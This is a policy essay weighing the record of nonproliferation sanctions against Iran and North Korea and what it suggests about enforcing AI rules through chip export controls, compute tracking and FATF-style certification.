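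Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this low rate leaves out most of what sanctions achieve. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Using global data from 1950 to 2000, he finds that the threat has since deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The governments that start anyway have little to lose, and this selection effect means that sanctions fall mainly on those least likely to give in.

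A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a government values a nuclear weapon at V, expects sanctions with probability p if it starts a programme, and would lose C from them. It starts if

V > pC.

Suppose 40 governments each value the weapon at 10. Thirty depend on American trade, aid and protection, so each would lose 15 under sanctions. The other ten are isolated and would each lose only 4.

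| | Chance of sanctions | Expected cost if dependent | Expected cost if isolated | Who starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak threat | 20% | 3 | 0.8 | All 40 |
| Credible threat | 90% | 13.5 | 3.6 | The 10 isolated governments |

When the threat is credible, ten governments start a programme, and the United States imposes sanctions on nine of them. If one of the nine gives up its programme, sanctions appear to work 11 per cent of the time. But 31 of the 40 governments now have no programme, and someone who studied only the nine would miss the 30 that did not start one.

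In the same model, sanctions can still stop an existing programme if the losses are larger than the government expected. A dependent government that started when the threat was weak may quit when it actually loses 15. Miller explains the American successes against South Korea and Taiwan this way, since both had begun before Congress acted. An isolated government may also expect to lose 4 but lose 12 because so many other countries join in. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, says that Miller's analysis helps explain in these terms why Iraq backed down, and why Iran did so at least temporarily.

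The statistical evidence for deterrence has a weakness, because Miller measures dependence partly by American aid and troops. A country with American troops on its soil has more to lose from sanctions, but it also needs its own bomb less. In the model, protection lowers V while dependence raises C, and either could explain why the country doesn't start a weapons programme. Miller answers that many of these countries already had American protection in the 1960s, but dependence on the United States is associated with fewer weapons programmes only after the laws of the 1970s.

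But other things changed in the same decade. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, had entered into force in 1970. Miller's result holds when he controls for whether a country had ratified the treaty, but Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may still capture some of the treaty's effect. Export controls are harder to rule out because they would have most hurt countries that bought from Western suppliers, and these were often the same countries that depended on the United States.

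Because of the selection effect, Iran's and North Korea's persistence is poor evidence about sanctions in general. And if the threat of sanctions deterred Taiwan or South Korea from trying again, that would not show whether bank restrictions slowed enrichment at Natanz.

### Trading partners and domestic coalitions

Sanctions hurt the target less if other countries keep trading with it. Early (2012), in *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States*, studied 96 episodes of US sanctions to see which third countries cut their trade with the target. American allies tended to cooperate when the target mattered little to their own trade, so their cooperation added little pressure. When they had a lot of profitable trade to lose, they kept trading and relied on the alliance to protect them. The target's own allies also traded more with it than other countries did.

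Iran's trade fits this pattern. The *Introduction for Busted Sanctions*, from a later book by Early, describes how the United Arab Emirates, a close US military partner since 1994, and Turkey, a NATO member, undermined the sanctions. Dubai had been a leading centre for this trade since the United States first imposed sanctions on Iran. Early's theory probably fits ordinary trade sanctions better than the bank measures of 2010–12, which threatened third countries' access to dollars. An ally may expect Washington to forgive some trade in household goods, but its largest bank can't safely assume the same leniency when its accounts in New York are at stake.

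Etel Solingen concentrates on politics inside the target country. Her earlier work examined why some governments want nuclear weapons. Her edited book on sanctions and nuclear proliferation examines rewards and penalties from abroad, and who in the target country gains or loses from them. In an IGCC interview, *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2012), she says that most governments that broke their nuclear promises in the previous two decades were inward-looking autocracies. These governments rely little on foreign trade and can shift losses onto the population, so the countries that most often face sanctions are also the hardest to influence.

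When sanctions make dollars scarce, a manufacturer who needs a foreign bank loses business and has reason to want a settlement. A smuggler or an importer with a government licence can charge more, and so has reason to oppose one. The same national loss can therefore push a government towards a settlement or away from it, depending on which group it listens to. In Iran, the Revolutionary Guards, an armed force with large business interests, may be among those who profit from isolation.

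Solingen still thought the record was better than it looked. In the interview, held before the Iran deal, she said that two and perhaps three of the four major cases since the 1990s suggested a success rate that might be "far from negligible". She named Libya, which gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and Iraq before the 2003 war. Her success rate is much higher than Miller's 14 per cent, partly because she counted only a few recent cases and included rewards as well as penalties.

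### The value of stopping

Foreign governments later helped to overthrow the rulers of both Iraq and Libya. The simple model does not account for this, because it assumes that a government will be left alone if it stops its programme. Miller addresses this problem in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that the United States has weakened its own threat by repeatedly punishing adversaries after they limited their nuclear work.

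Let q be the chance that a country suffers the sanctions even if it has no programme. The cost that matters to its decision is then only the difference between the two situations, so it starts or continues if

V > (p − q)C.

If p is 90 per cent, C is 15 and q is zero, the threat is worth 13.5, which outweighs a weapon worth 10. If q rises to 40 per cent, the threat falls to 7.5 and no longer outweighs the weapon, even though the sanctions are as painful as before. Harsher sanctions help only if the target believes that stopping will end them.

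Solingen describes a related problem with "serial transgressors", her term for governments that also sponsor terrorism, launder money or abuse their own citizens. If the United States keeps sanctions over these other matters, such a government gains less from a nuclear concession. Iran had this problem after 2016, when many foreign banks stayed away because of the remaining US sanctions. Miller suggests that Washington should sometimes lift non-nuclear sanctions too, but that would give up pressure on the other issues.

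Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) expect American pressure to weaken for broader reasons, including a less favourable balance of power, political polarisation at home and reduced US legitimacy. A rival power that offers markets lowers C, and a new president who may reverse a deal raises q.

Andrew Coe, another contributor to the discussion by Saunders and colleagues, disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than penalties. He argues that a reward can in principle change a government's choice just as a penalty would, if the government expects to get it only by stopping its weapons programme. He says France and Pakistan ignored American offers because both expected to get the benefits anyway.

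North Korea's history gives his argument some support. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, the country froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors, and the freeze lasted eight years. No later financial measure demonstrably stopped a route to a bomb for that long. But during the freeze North Korea secretly began work on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised.

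### Banco Delta Asia, 2005–07

The US measure against Banco Delta Asia is the clearest case of North Korea bargaining over a financial restriction. The Treasury announced it on 15 September 2005. Besides the $25 million frozen in Macau, North Korea lost accounts at other banks that feared similar treatment. Four days after the announcement, North Korea signed a joint statement with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia, promising to abandon its nuclear weapons.

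North Korea stopped attending the six-country talks after November 2005 and demanded its money back. It launched seven missiles in July 2006 and carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October. On 31 October it agreed to return to the talks, where the Americans had promised to discuss the financial measures. In February 2007 it agreed to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon within 60 days in exchange for fuel oil, and the Americans promised to settle the bank dispute.

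The settlement was hard to carry out even after Washington wanted it. Macau was ready to release the funds, but commercial banks refused to handle them because the Treasury had confirmed its finding against Banco Delta Asia days earlier. The deadline for the shutdown passed in April. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank transferred the money to a Russian commercial bank. North Korea confirmed in late June that it had the money, and inspectors verified the shutdown in mid-July.

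Supporters of financial pressure see this as proof that it works. The frozen sum was only about 1 per cent of North Korea's yearly imports, yet its diplomats put off almost everything else until the money was returned. They probably cared less about the $25 million than about the other banks that had stopped doing business with North Korea. The timing in 2007 also supports this view, because North Korea shut the reactor only after the money arrived.

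There are reasons to doubt the opposite reading, that the freeze wrecked a promising negotiation and provoked the nuclear test. North Korea did give the freeze as its reason for staying away from the talks, but a nuclear test takes more than a few months to prepare. The joint statement was also fragile from the start. The day after signing it, North Korea said it expected a civilian reactor before it would disarm, a condition the Americans had not accepted. The freeze may have affected the timing of the test, but it is unlikely to be the reason North Korea wanted one.

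The test also changed the American position. The United States had refused to negotiate over the bank, but within months it was discussing the return of the money directly with North Korean diplomats. China, angry about the test, pressed North Korea to return to talks, and President George W. Bush's party lost control of Congress in November. Both governments therefore came under pressure and made concessions before the shutdown.

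The delay to the weapons programme was real but limited. At full power the Yongbyon reactor makes about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one weapon. In the 22 months between the Treasury's announcement and the shutdown, it could have made about 11 kg. Inspectors stayed until April 2009, when North Korea expelled them after the talks collapsed, so the agreement prevented the production of perhaps another 10 kg. The fuel oil, the return of the money and the wider promise of better relations all helped bring about that pause, so it can't all be credited to the bank measure.

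### What brought Iran to the 2015 deal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Sanctions and Nonproliferation in North Korea and Iran* (2011) concluded that sanctions had imposed enormous costs on both countries without changing their nuclear calculations. Two years later Iran accepted an interim deal, which defenders of sanctions attribute to the banking and oil measures imposed in between, in 2011–12.

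Others give more weight to an American concession. For years the United States had insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012 without result. When they met again in March 2013, the Americans said they could consider a small enrichment programme under strict limits. Another explanation is the election that June of President Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to repair Iran's economy and end its isolation.

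These explanations predict different timing.

| Explanation | When Iran should have changed course | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and banking sanctions | As losses grew in 2012, under any president | Iran agreed to secret talks in 2012 but conceded little for another year |
| US acceptance of enrichment | Soon after March 2013, even without new losses | No breakthrough until the autumn |
| The 2013 election | Only after Rouhani took office in August | An interim deal on 24 November, less than four months later |

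The election fits the dates best, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, had the final say on nuclear policy and allowed the secret talks while Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still president. In a televised campaign debate, Khamenei's foreign policy adviser, Ali Akbar Velayati, attacked the chief nuclear negotiator for achieving nothing while sanctions grew. Part of the ruling elite evidently already wanted a settlement before the election.

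Sanctions also influenced the election. Rouhani argued that centrifuges should spin, but that people's lives should too. He won just under 51 per cent of the vote in the first round, about three times his nearest rival's share. Voters also blamed Ahmadinejad for inflation and mismanagement, so sanctions don't fully explain Rouhani's victory, but his campaign would probably have been very different without them.

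Iran's earlier offers support the enrichment explanation. In March 2005, before any UN sanctions, Iran proposed to Britain, France and Germany that it would keep enrichment at a low level, turn the enriched uranium into reactor fuel and start with about 3,000 centrifuges. The Europeans rejected the proposal because they wanted no enrichment at all. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges. On this view, the United States got a deal after a decade of pressure that it could have had earlier on better terms.

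This comparison makes the 2005 offer look better than it was, because Iran planned to expand well beyond 3,000 centrifuges in later stages. The 2015 deal capped the number of centrifuges for ten years and the uranium stock for fifteen, gave inspectors much more access and removed the core of the Arak reactor. It also required Iran to dismantle equipment it had already paid for, whereas in 2005 Iran was mostly offering to build slowly. But Iran had installed most of that equipment while under sanctions, so part of the deal's achievement was undoing growth that pressure had failed to prevent.

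NC State's *Study* (2016), a university press release about research led by Bruce McDonald, rejects the idea that the deal proves that sanctions worked. It argues that sanctions lead to higher military spending, which offsets the economic damage. Iran is a poor example for this argument, because the better evidence points to a large fall in its military budget after 2012, and its economy still lost a sixth or more of its output.

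The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Sanctions made relief valuable, the American concession gave Iran terms it could defend at home, and the election brought in people who wanted to use the opportunity. The deal itself is evidence that Iran valued relief, because it accepted limits on its programme in exchange for access to banks and oil markets. The deal is also evidence against the strongest claims for pressure, because Iran refused to give up enrichment even with its economy in its worst state for years, and the United States had to drop the demand.

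In the model, sanctions raised C, and the offer lowered q, the chance that Iran would suffer even if it complied. The American concession also reduced what Iran had to give up. An analyst who credits the whole deal to any one of these changes has to explain why Iran did not agree to it before the others happened.

### The Hanoi summit

Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019 and left without an agreement. Trump said that North Korea had wanted all the sanctions lifted. That night North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, told reporters that his country had asked for relief only from the parts of five of the eleven UN sanctions resolutions that hurt the civilian economy. He said it had offered in return to dismantle all its plutonium and uranium production facilities at Yongbyon with American experts observing.

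Both descriptions were roughly accurate. The five resolutions, from 2016 and 2017, contained almost all the UN bans on coal, textiles, seafood and other ordinary trade. Lifting them would have left the arms embargo and the restrictions on weapons-related goods in force but ended most of the economic pressure. The Americans also wanted North Korea to give up enrichment sites outside Yongbyon, but North Korea did not offer to do so.

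Kim's request for sanctions relief in Hanoi is good evidence that the trade bans hurt. He could have concentrated on a peace declaration or an end to American military exercises, both of which his diplomats had raised before. The request is weaker evidence of how much the bans hurt, because any negotiator asks for what he wants most and opens with a high demand.

Harsher sanctions can also fail to produce a deal because the side imposing them has more leverage to lose by lifting them. Suppose North Korea values sanctions relief at 10 and Yongbyon at 6, so it would close Yongbyon in exchange for relief. The United States values the closure at 5 but the leverage it would give up at 8, so it refuses. Tighter sanctions might raise the value of relief to North Korea to 14, and it would then offer to close a second plant that it values at 5. But if the United States now values its leverage at 11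 and the second closure at only 4, it refuses again, because the two closures together are worth only 9 to it.

The American refusal made sense only if the leverage from sanctions would last, and it weakened. North Korea later found income from theft and from Russia, as its recovery since 2023 suggests. In September 2025 Kim said he was willing to talk if the United States stopped demanding denuclearisation, but would not trade his weapons for an end to sanctions. The offer in Hanoi might have failed anyway, because the two sides never agreed on what North Korea would close or how to verify it. Still, the United States could probably have got more for lifting sanctions in 2019 than it could now.

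The events after Hanoi also suggest that the economic harm from sanctions was limited. Kim gave the Americans until the end of 2019 to change their position. When they did not, he told his party to prepare for a long period under sanctions. A few weeks later he closed the border because of the pandemic, cutting off much of the country's trade, which a government desperate for trade would have found hard to do.

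### Escalation to gain bargaining power

Pressure can also make a country expand its programme to have more to trade. Iran kept to the nuclear deal for a year after the United States left it in May 2018. In May 2019, days after the United States ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, Iran announced it would stop observing some of the deal's limits. It gave the remaining members 60 days to protect its oil and banking business, and said it would take further steps if they failed.

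The way Iran did this looks like bargaining. It announced its steps in advance with deadlines, said what it wanted in return, and said it could reverse them. The early steps brought it little closer to a weapon. In July 2019 it slightly exceeded the permitted stock of enriched uranium and raised enrichment from 3.67 to about 4.5 per cent. A country racing to build a bomb would have had strong reason to act quickly and in secret.

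The pace of enrichment in 2023 also followed diplomacy. Iran cut its production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to about 3 kg a month from June, while it was negotiating over prisoners and $6 billion of oil money held in South Korea. The money moved to Qatar in September, but the United States blocked access to it after Hamas attacked Israel in October. At the end of November Iran raised production to about 9 kg a month. The war in Gaza could also have prompted the increase, but a shortage of money can't easily explain a slowdown that ended just after Iran lost access to the funds.

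Bargaining does not explain every increase. Iran's two largest jumps in enrichment level followed the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and the sabotage at Natanz, and Iran may have wanted to punish its attackers or satisfy opinion at home. A programme begun to gain leverage in negotiations can also have effects that last beyond an agreement, because engineers keep what they learned about running better centrifuges even if the machines are removed.

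Iran had far more enriched uranium in 2025 than it would have had under the 2015 limits, so the American withdrawal and the sanctions that followed almost certainly sped up enrichment up to that point. Critics of the deal point out that its main limits on centrifuges would have begun to expire in the mid-2020s, and that sanctions relief gave Iran money for missiles and allied militias. These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that renewed pressure slowed enrichment before 2025.

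The episode also does not prove that sanctions always provoke escalation. Iran had an agreement it could use to its advantage, and it could blame the United States for breaking it. In Miller's terms, the withdrawal raised q, because Iran had complied and faced the sanctions anyway. The same sanctions might have had a different effect on a country that had rejected every offer.

### The negotiating positions in 2026

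American officials again say that economic pain is forcing Iran to make concessions, but Iran still refuses to let inspectors back into its enrichment sites during the war.

Iran's refusal may serve at least two purposes. Uncertainty about its enriched uranium gives it something to trade, much as higher enrichment levels did after 2019. Refusing also protects it from enemies who could use inspectors' reports to find the surviving material and choose which buildings to bomb next. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping to justify the attacks of June 2025, and their parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

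If Iran refuses inspections mainly because it fears another attack, tighter sanctions would not remove that fear, and a promise of sanctions relief might not either. Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran's leaders therefore have cause to doubt that negotiating will protect them.

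Iran's public condition is an end to the war, which suggests that security now matters more to it than access to banks. But the American naval blockade is part of the war, so a ceasefire that lifted it would also restore oil income. The order of events in a settlement could help separate the two motives. If Iran readmitted inspectors after the attacks and the blockade ended but while the banking sanctions remained, that would suggest those sanctions had not been the main obstacle. If Iran kept inspectors out until foreign banks would handle its money again, the American account would look much stronger.

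## What the record suggests about enforcing AI rules by restricting compute

Compute-based enforcement means making a state or company follow AI rules by controlling, tracking or withholding the chips that train and run AI systems. It resembles the export controls on steel and carbon fibre for Iran's centrifuges more than the closing of bank accounts, because chips are physical goods that few companies can make. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from American controls on chip sales to China, which have raised the price of compute there and probably delayed Chinese AI by some months. But the United States has used these controls to slow a rival rather than to make a state keep an agreement.

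### How governments could withhold compute

The most familiar method is export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, and it also restricts the machines that make them. These controls need the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea (Belfield 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

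Customer checks apply to rented compute. A cloud provider, which rents out chips in its data centres, would find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for, much as a bank does. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several. The checks also miss chips that an AI company runs in its own data centre. The company can start training without anyone's help, whereas a foreign bank transfer always needs a bank that could refuse it.

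Location checks are meant to show whether a chip has left the country where its buyer was supposed to use it. In the strictest version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply takes t milliseconds in all, the chip is at most

d = 200 × t/2

kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is no more than 200 km from it and can't be in China. A slow answer proves little, since the network may simply be busy, and even a fast one doesn't show who is using the chip.

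An international agreement could also deny chips to countries that stay outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to everyone else, and a central body would track the transfers. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict exports of the best chips to states that don't comply with an international AI inspectorate.

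Much of the technology for stricter enforcement doesn't exist yet. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations, so that inspectors could check how much training a country had done. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years to spread them widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Some simpler tools are ready, such as software that can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who are trying to hide what they do.

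### Certification on the FATF model

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would do for AI roughly what FATF does for money laundering. It would assess each country's laws and regulators against a common standard and certify the countries that met it. Governments would have to license data centres with more than about a thousand advanced chips and companies that train very large models. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

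FATF depends on governments and banks to react to its lists. Trager and colleagues suggest going further by making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would lose its own certificate. Several governments usually have to agree before a rule-breaker is punished, but under this scheme the penalty would apply unless they agreed to waive it.

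The paper acknowledges that this design could unravel if a large market left. Suppose a supplier country earns 40 from selling to members and could earn 10 from selling to outsiders, but would lose the members' business if it did. It therefore stays in. If a market worth 35 then leaves, the supplier can earn only 5 from members but 45 from outsiders, so it leaves too.

FATF's record suggests such a list would influence some governments. Grey-listing seems to reduce capital inflows modestly even though it doesn't prohibit any transactions, and a certificate backed by trade penalties should have a larger effect. But most grey-listed governments want foreign capital and have little reason to defend weak banking laws. A government that thinks advanced AI will decide its military future has a much stronger reason to hold out, as Iran and North Korea have done on the blacklist.

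Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, made a newer case for the FATF model in Fortune (2026), arguing that nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison for AI. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and verifiable tests, she argues, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure in many countries. This is a good argument for copying how FATF sets standards, since banks and AI companies both compete across borders and can gain by being less careful than their rivals. The argument is less convincing for enforcement, because the data centres that train the largest models are also identifiable sites.

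The United States has created something close to a grey list for chips. In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the agency will consider how well each country's own export controls work. Unlike FATF's list, this one is legally binding, and a single government decides which countries are on it.

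### American policy up to December 2026

American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, developed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the early rules. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then imposed its own restrictions on it. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for the more powerful H200, on conditions that included limiting shipments to China to half of those to American customers.

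Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In November it announced that it had stopped these sales, but gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the United States still bans sales of Nvidia's two newer chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin, to China.

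Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The new BIS rule requires a licence if a data centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, these would take almost 13 months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A run ten times larger would take more than ten years.

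The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to such services, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence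 bill every year for half a century, so all three acts will probably become law.

The industry's technical objections to tracking have weakened. In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in November Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. The staff never put this in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its chips.

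### How many chips smugglers brought to China

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents measure the combined computing power of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. The central estimate, which Epoch AI reached using two methods, is about a third of all the AI compute in China.

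The diversion route starts with chips that left lawful channels. Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine tenths of these come from just two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounted the total. It then allowed for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

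smuggled chips = credible detected chips / detection rate.

Most of the range in this estimate of smuggled chips comes from the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch AI used a central value of about 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its lower bound is 10 per cent, and it gives the upper bound as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another. This method produces an estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which implies that roughly 130,000 were credibly detected. The same 130,000 would imply 1.3 million smuggled at a detection rate of 10 per cent, but only about 160,000 at 80 per cent.

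For the resale route, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sold, following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security. For 2024, the middle of its ranges is about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. For the whole period to the end of 2025, this method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is even less precise than the one for the diversion route, because average sales per vendor could be from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

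The published interval is probably too narrow because Epoch AI treated the errors in the two estimates as independent. It averaged random draws from each, and a very low draw from one is usually paired with a higher draw from the other. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is therefore above that of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000). But both estimates depend on what journalists and prosecutors found, and some of the same cases appear in both.

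Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two of the cases, the manufacturer's price was about $25,000 per H100. China paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the computing power of only 220,000 H100s.

| Source of compute | Approximate price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| H100 at the manufacturer's price | $25,000 |
| Smuggled H100 at 1.5–2 times that price | $37,500–50,000 |
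| H20 sold legally in China | $82,000 |

Smuggled chips were thus cheaper than legal ones per unit of raw computing power. This comparison understates the H20's value, because the chip has a lot of memory and runs models better than its speed suggests. Still, the price difference helps explain why Chinese companies turned to smugglers even when they could buy from Nvidia.

The mark-up adds to a company's costs, though a rich company can afford it. If chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, paying 1.5 to 2 times as much for them raises the total by 30 to 60 per cent. Higher prices may also draw in more capable smugglers, as with North Korea's middlemen. Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six chips, while the alleged Supermicro scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers.

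### Whether the controls preserved a lead

Supporters of the controls can point to the gap in compute between the United States and China, though the controls explain only part of it, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. China's true share may be smaller. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies a Chinese share of about 9 per cent.

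Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in compute would suggest. In a separate analysis early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

A rough calculation can turn a shortage of compute into a delay. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. If a country has 1/k of the compute it would otherwise have, and its largest training runs shrink in proportion, it falls behind by

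D = 6 × log₂ k

months. A fivefold gap gives about 14 months. The observed lag is half of that, probably because Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, rent others abroad and learn from American models.

The same formula gives an idea of how much smuggling has mattered. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025.

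| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute | Extra delay if none had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 2 months |
| 660,000 | 35% | 4 months |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 7 months |

These delays are upper estimates, because Chinese companies would have replaced some of the missing chips by renting more abroad. Renting may already matter more than smuggling. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new BIS rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. That amount is about twenty times the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

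Critics think the controls leak too much to slow China for long and give it a reason to make its own chips. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports them. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, while it urged companies to buy Chinese processors. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so by Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, Beijing was holding back nearly as much compute as smugglers had brought in. Beijing thinks either that building its chip industry is worth a shortage now or that its companies already have enough compute.

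China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022, so the controls can't be the only reason it is building one. The restrictions on chips help that industry by guaranteeing it customers, while the restrictions on chipmaking machines hold it back by limiting what it can sell them, so the two partly work against each other.

Both sides could be right about different years. Suppose the controls halve China's compute, a six-month delay by the formula, but lead China to become self-sufficient in 2031 instead of 2035. The United States would have a longer lead until 2031, but would lose the ability to threaten to withhold chips four years earlier. For the period up to 2025, the evidence favours the supporters, since companies would not pay up to twice the normal price for chips if they had a good substitute, but evidence about self-sufficiency will take years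 to arrive.

### Chips compared with money and centrifuge parts

| Feature | Weapons programmes | Compute | Easier to control than money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity needed | One payment or shipment can matter | Thousands of chips or more for a large training run | Yes |
| Ageing | Money and enriched uranium keep their use | Chips fall behind the frontier within a few years | Yes for the frontier, no for a fixed limit |
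| Suppliers | Many banks, few makers of some parts | Very few makers, many resellers | Yes at the factory, less so afterwards |
| Substitutes | Cryptocurrency, barter, home-made parts | Chinese chips, rented compute, better software | Unclear |
| Visibility | False names, hidden plants | Large data centres need a lot of power | Yes for large sites |
| Value of delay | High until the first few weapons | Depends on how others use the time | Not a question of control |

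A weapons programme may need a single part worth a few hundred thousand dollars, while a large training run needs warehouses of chips. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days, and one of 10²⁷ needs about 290,000. The servers in the Supermicro case would have been enough for almost five of the smaller runs at once, but would have supplied only half the chips for the larger one. A developer relying on smuggling at that scale could be a serious competitor but would find it hard to lead.

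Trager and colleagues note that running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, and they expect determined states to be able to steal one. Withholding chips would therefore do little to stop a state that had stolen a model from running it.

A stock of chips loses its relative value quickly, whereas uranium enriched in 2025 will still be usable in a weapon in 2050. If leading training runs double in size every six months, a stock large enough for today's largest run will provide only a sixteenth of the compute needed for the largest run two years from now. An embargo on chips therefore hurts a country more each year it tries to keep up.

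The ageing of chips doesn't help enforce a treaty that forbids everyone from training systems above a fixed level of capability, because old chips still work and better software gets more out of them. If the compute needed for a forbidden system halved every year, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 of the same chips in three years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller data centres.

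Chip production is unusually concentrated. Nvidia dominates design, a few factories can make the best chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines that print their circuits. Money also has a bottleneck, in the dollar accounts that banks hold in New York, but people can avoid it by using cash or cryptocurrency, while ASML is harder to avoid. The smuggling cases began further down the supply chain, among server makers, cloud companies and resellers, where there are many more firms.

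Controls also cost a supplier little revenue when it can't meet demand. Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the new BIS rule would not reduce the company's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its chips. A bank that gives up Iranian business, or a refinery that gives up Iranian oil, may have no ready replacement. If chip supply catches up with demand, companies will have more reason to lobby against the controls, as Nvidia did in 2025.

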